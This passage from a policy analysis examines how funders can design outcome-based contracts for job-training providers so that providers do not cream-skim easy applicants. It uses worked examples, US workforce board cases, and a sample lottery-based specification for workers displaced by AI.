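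Placement fees may be useless for people who are years away from a job, because no affordable fee would make helping them worthwhile for a provider. The OECD's *Raising the bar* recommends also paying for progress toward agreed goals, as judged by a counselor at the public employment service, according to an extract in Job Market Monitor (2024). The counselor's judgment is less objective than a wage record, but it does not come from the provider being paid.

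### Counting people who drop out or never get in

If a placement rate counts everyone who starts a course, a provider can't improve it by losing weak students. Workforce Pell will stop counting this way in 2029. Counting everyone who starts also gives the provider a stronger reason to admit selectively, or to delay the official start until weaker students have left. A contract can prevent the delay by counting people from the day the agency offers them a place.

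A funder could also count all qualified applicants, including those who did not get a place. Suppose 100 type A and 100 type B applicants qualify for 100 places.

| Who gets the 100 places | Trainees who find work | Applicants who find work, out of 200 | Jobs the training adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 type A | 84 | 119 | 4 |
| 50 of each type | 67 | 124.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 type B | 50 | 130 | 15 |
| 100 type A, in a course that teaches nothing | 80 | 115 | 0 |

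If only trainees' jobs are counted, the provider does best by admitting type A applicants, but if all applicants' jobs are counted, it does best by admitting type B. Without training, 115 of the 200 applicants would find work regardless of who was admitted, so the number of all applicants who find work can rise above 115 only if the course helps people who would not otherwise have found a job.

The provider could raise the total above 115 by attracting more type A applicants, so the agency would have to handle applications itself and adjust for who applied. Chance also affects the provider's score more, because the score depends partly on people it never taught. With 200 applicants, chance would often move the total up or down by about six, which is more than half the difference between the best and worst choices of trainees, so the measure would work better over several years.

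Keeping a list of applicants also lets a funder audit rejections. Suppose a provider says it requires an 8th-grade reading level, and the funder retests 50 applicants the provider rejected for reading below that level. If 15 of them meet the requirement, the provider has been using some other criterion. This audit is cheap, but it misses people whom a receptionist talked out of applying.

### Making less money depend on outcomes

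A provider gains less from selection if less of its income depends on who finds work. If the funder pays $3,500 for teaching and $1,000 per placement, the provider makes $340 more profit on a type A trainee than on a type B trainee. With an $8,000 placement fee as its only income, the difference was $2,720. The drawback is that the provider also earns only $1,000, instead of $8,000, for each extra placement it achieves by teaching well.

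Evidence from colleges suggests that selection rises slightly with the money at stake. Higher Ed Dive describes research that linked each additional percentage point of funding tied to results with a 0.9-point rise in the SAT score at the 25th percentile of a college's students. Ten more points of funding would go with a rise of about 9 points on a 1,600-point scale. Ortagus, Rosinger and colleagues found in *A National Analysis of the Impact of Performance-Based Funding on Completion Outcomes* that universities with a lot of money at stake produced fewer bachelor's degrees.

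Some US workforce boards already use partial payment. Sackett, Majeed and Berkowitz (2026), in *Stronger Outcomes by Design*, describe several contracts:

- The board for Pittsburgh and Allegheny County pays training providers half the money at enrollment and half when the trainee earns a credential.
- Memphis paid a provider of temporary jobs for people leaving prison 40 percent at enrollment, 40 percent when the temporary job ended, and 20 percent on placement in a regular job.
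- San Francisco tied 10 percent of its career center grants to placing people with barriers to employment in jobs above the minimum wage.

Under Allegheny County's terms, a provider gains by choosing people who will finish, but not by choosing people who will find work. If 95 percent of type A and 75 percent of type B completed a course priced at $4,000, type A would bring in $400 more per trainee on average. That gives the provider much less reason to select than a large placement fee would. However, a provider could collect the first half of the payment and then neglect the trainee, or hand out credentials that employers ignore.

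Sackett and colleagues praise the contract for steering money toward providers with high completion rates, such as Per Scholas, and away from weaker ones. But completion is an outcome that providers can improve by screening applicants carefully. Per Scholas also has evidence from lottery trials, which most providers lack.

Paying for credentials can go wrong, as it did in Texas. Nearly all credentials met the state's first standard for a valuable credential, and the legislature later added a wage floor, which the state set at $30,000 a year. Certificates accounted for about half of the growth in credentials from 2023 to 2025. Texas graduates average 1.9 awards each, so a college can raise its count without helping more people. The state now pays for no more than seven credentials per student in five years. A funder of short courses could pay once per person, and only for a credential that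 an outside body examines.

The cost of verifying results can also make a contract unworkable. WIOA lets local boards reserve up to 10 percent of some of their funds for pay-for-performance contracts, but Sackett and colleagues know of no board that has made a payment under that provision. Boards must do a feasibility study and hire an independent party to verify the outcomes. The Labor Department now invites states to request a 50 percent limit, according to Results for America's *Unlocking a Moneyball Moment for Workforce Development* (2026), but a higher limit does not reduce the cost of verification.

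States can also publish results without paying for them, though Valand and Avins report that many now publish little that an applicant could use. Publishing results gives providers less reason to select applicants than paying for results does, but some reason remains because applicants who see only raw placement rates will be drawn to schools that skim. New Jersey requires providers with scores in the bottom tenth to follow a corrective plan, and removes them only if they have not improved in two years. This gives a good school with hard-to-place students time to explain its low score.

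Funders could also rotate measures. Suppose a funder agrees to pay for employment in the second, fourth or sixth quarter after the course, and draws lots afterward to decide which. A provider that pushes trainees into jobs lasting just long enough for the second-quarter check would usually gain nothing. But type A trainees are more likely than type B to be working in all three quarters, so rotation discourages tricks with timing but does not reduce cream-skimming.

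### A sample specification for displaced workers

Suppose a fund wants to train 1,000 workers a year whose occupations AI has affected, and it has 2,000 qualified applicants. It accepts people according to the occupation they lost and doesn't ask them to prove that AI was the cause, because employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. Teaching costs $4,000 per trainee. The running costs below are rough estimates that assume staff time costs $60 an hour.

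| Part | Rule | Failure it addresses | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | The training agency tests applicants, offers six weeks of job-search help, and draws lots among those still out of work. It assigns winners at random where two providers teach the same course. | Providers choosing people who would find work anyway | $180,000 |
| Measure | Wage records show who has a job two quarters after the course's scheduled end. Everyone who accepts a place counts. | Providers moving exit dates or shedding weak trainees | $60,000 |
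| Adjustment | Placement fees are higher for harder-to-place groups, and all fees rise in a year when fewer lottery losers find work. | Prices based on an old job market | Included in the $60,000 |
| Payment | The provider gets $3,500 for verified teaching, plus $700 per placement for type A or $1,200 for type B. | Parking, and profit from easy cases | About $4.1 million, including the teaching |
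| Audit | Staff make 60 unannounced visits, telephone 200 trainees and retest 100 rejected applicants. | Classes that exist only on paper, and unfair rejections | $47,000 |

The running costs come to about $287,000, or 7 percent of what the fund pays providers. Intake is the largest item, at an hour and a half per applicant, and most training agencies already do some of that work.

The adjustment responds to changes in the job market sooner than WIOA's model does. If AI cuts hiring in clerical work this year, fewer clerks who lost the draw will find jobs, and the fund will see the drop in the next wage records. It can then raise the fee for clerks without waiting for the change to show up in a regression on data several years old. The wage records will still arrive some months late, and a small occupation will have too few applicants who lost the draw for a reliable estimate.

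The placement fee is small, so the fund needs another way to get rid of bad courses. For a course with 200 places a year, it could compare about 600 lottery winners with 600 losers after three years. If nearly all the winners enrolled, that would probably be enough to detect an effect of 8 percentage points or more on employment. The fund could then drop courses with no visible benefit, though it would sometimes drop a course that helped a little.

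The admission rule also has drawbacks for applicants. Someone who plainly needs a new occupation has to spend six weeks on job-search help first, and a receptionist with no savings may take a bad job in the meantime, while an analyst with savings can wait for the draw. The fund could exempt people whose occupation is shrinking fast, but it would then have to decide which occupations those are. If there are enough places for everyone, the lottery is also hard to defend, and the agency should admit all the qualified applicants and give up the comparison group.

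A fund with only 50 places a year would learn almost nothing from the draw, because a few lucky placements would change its figures more than good teaching would. It would do better to keep the agency's admission test and the unannounced visits, pay a fixed price for teaching, and use the placement rate only as a reason to ask questions.
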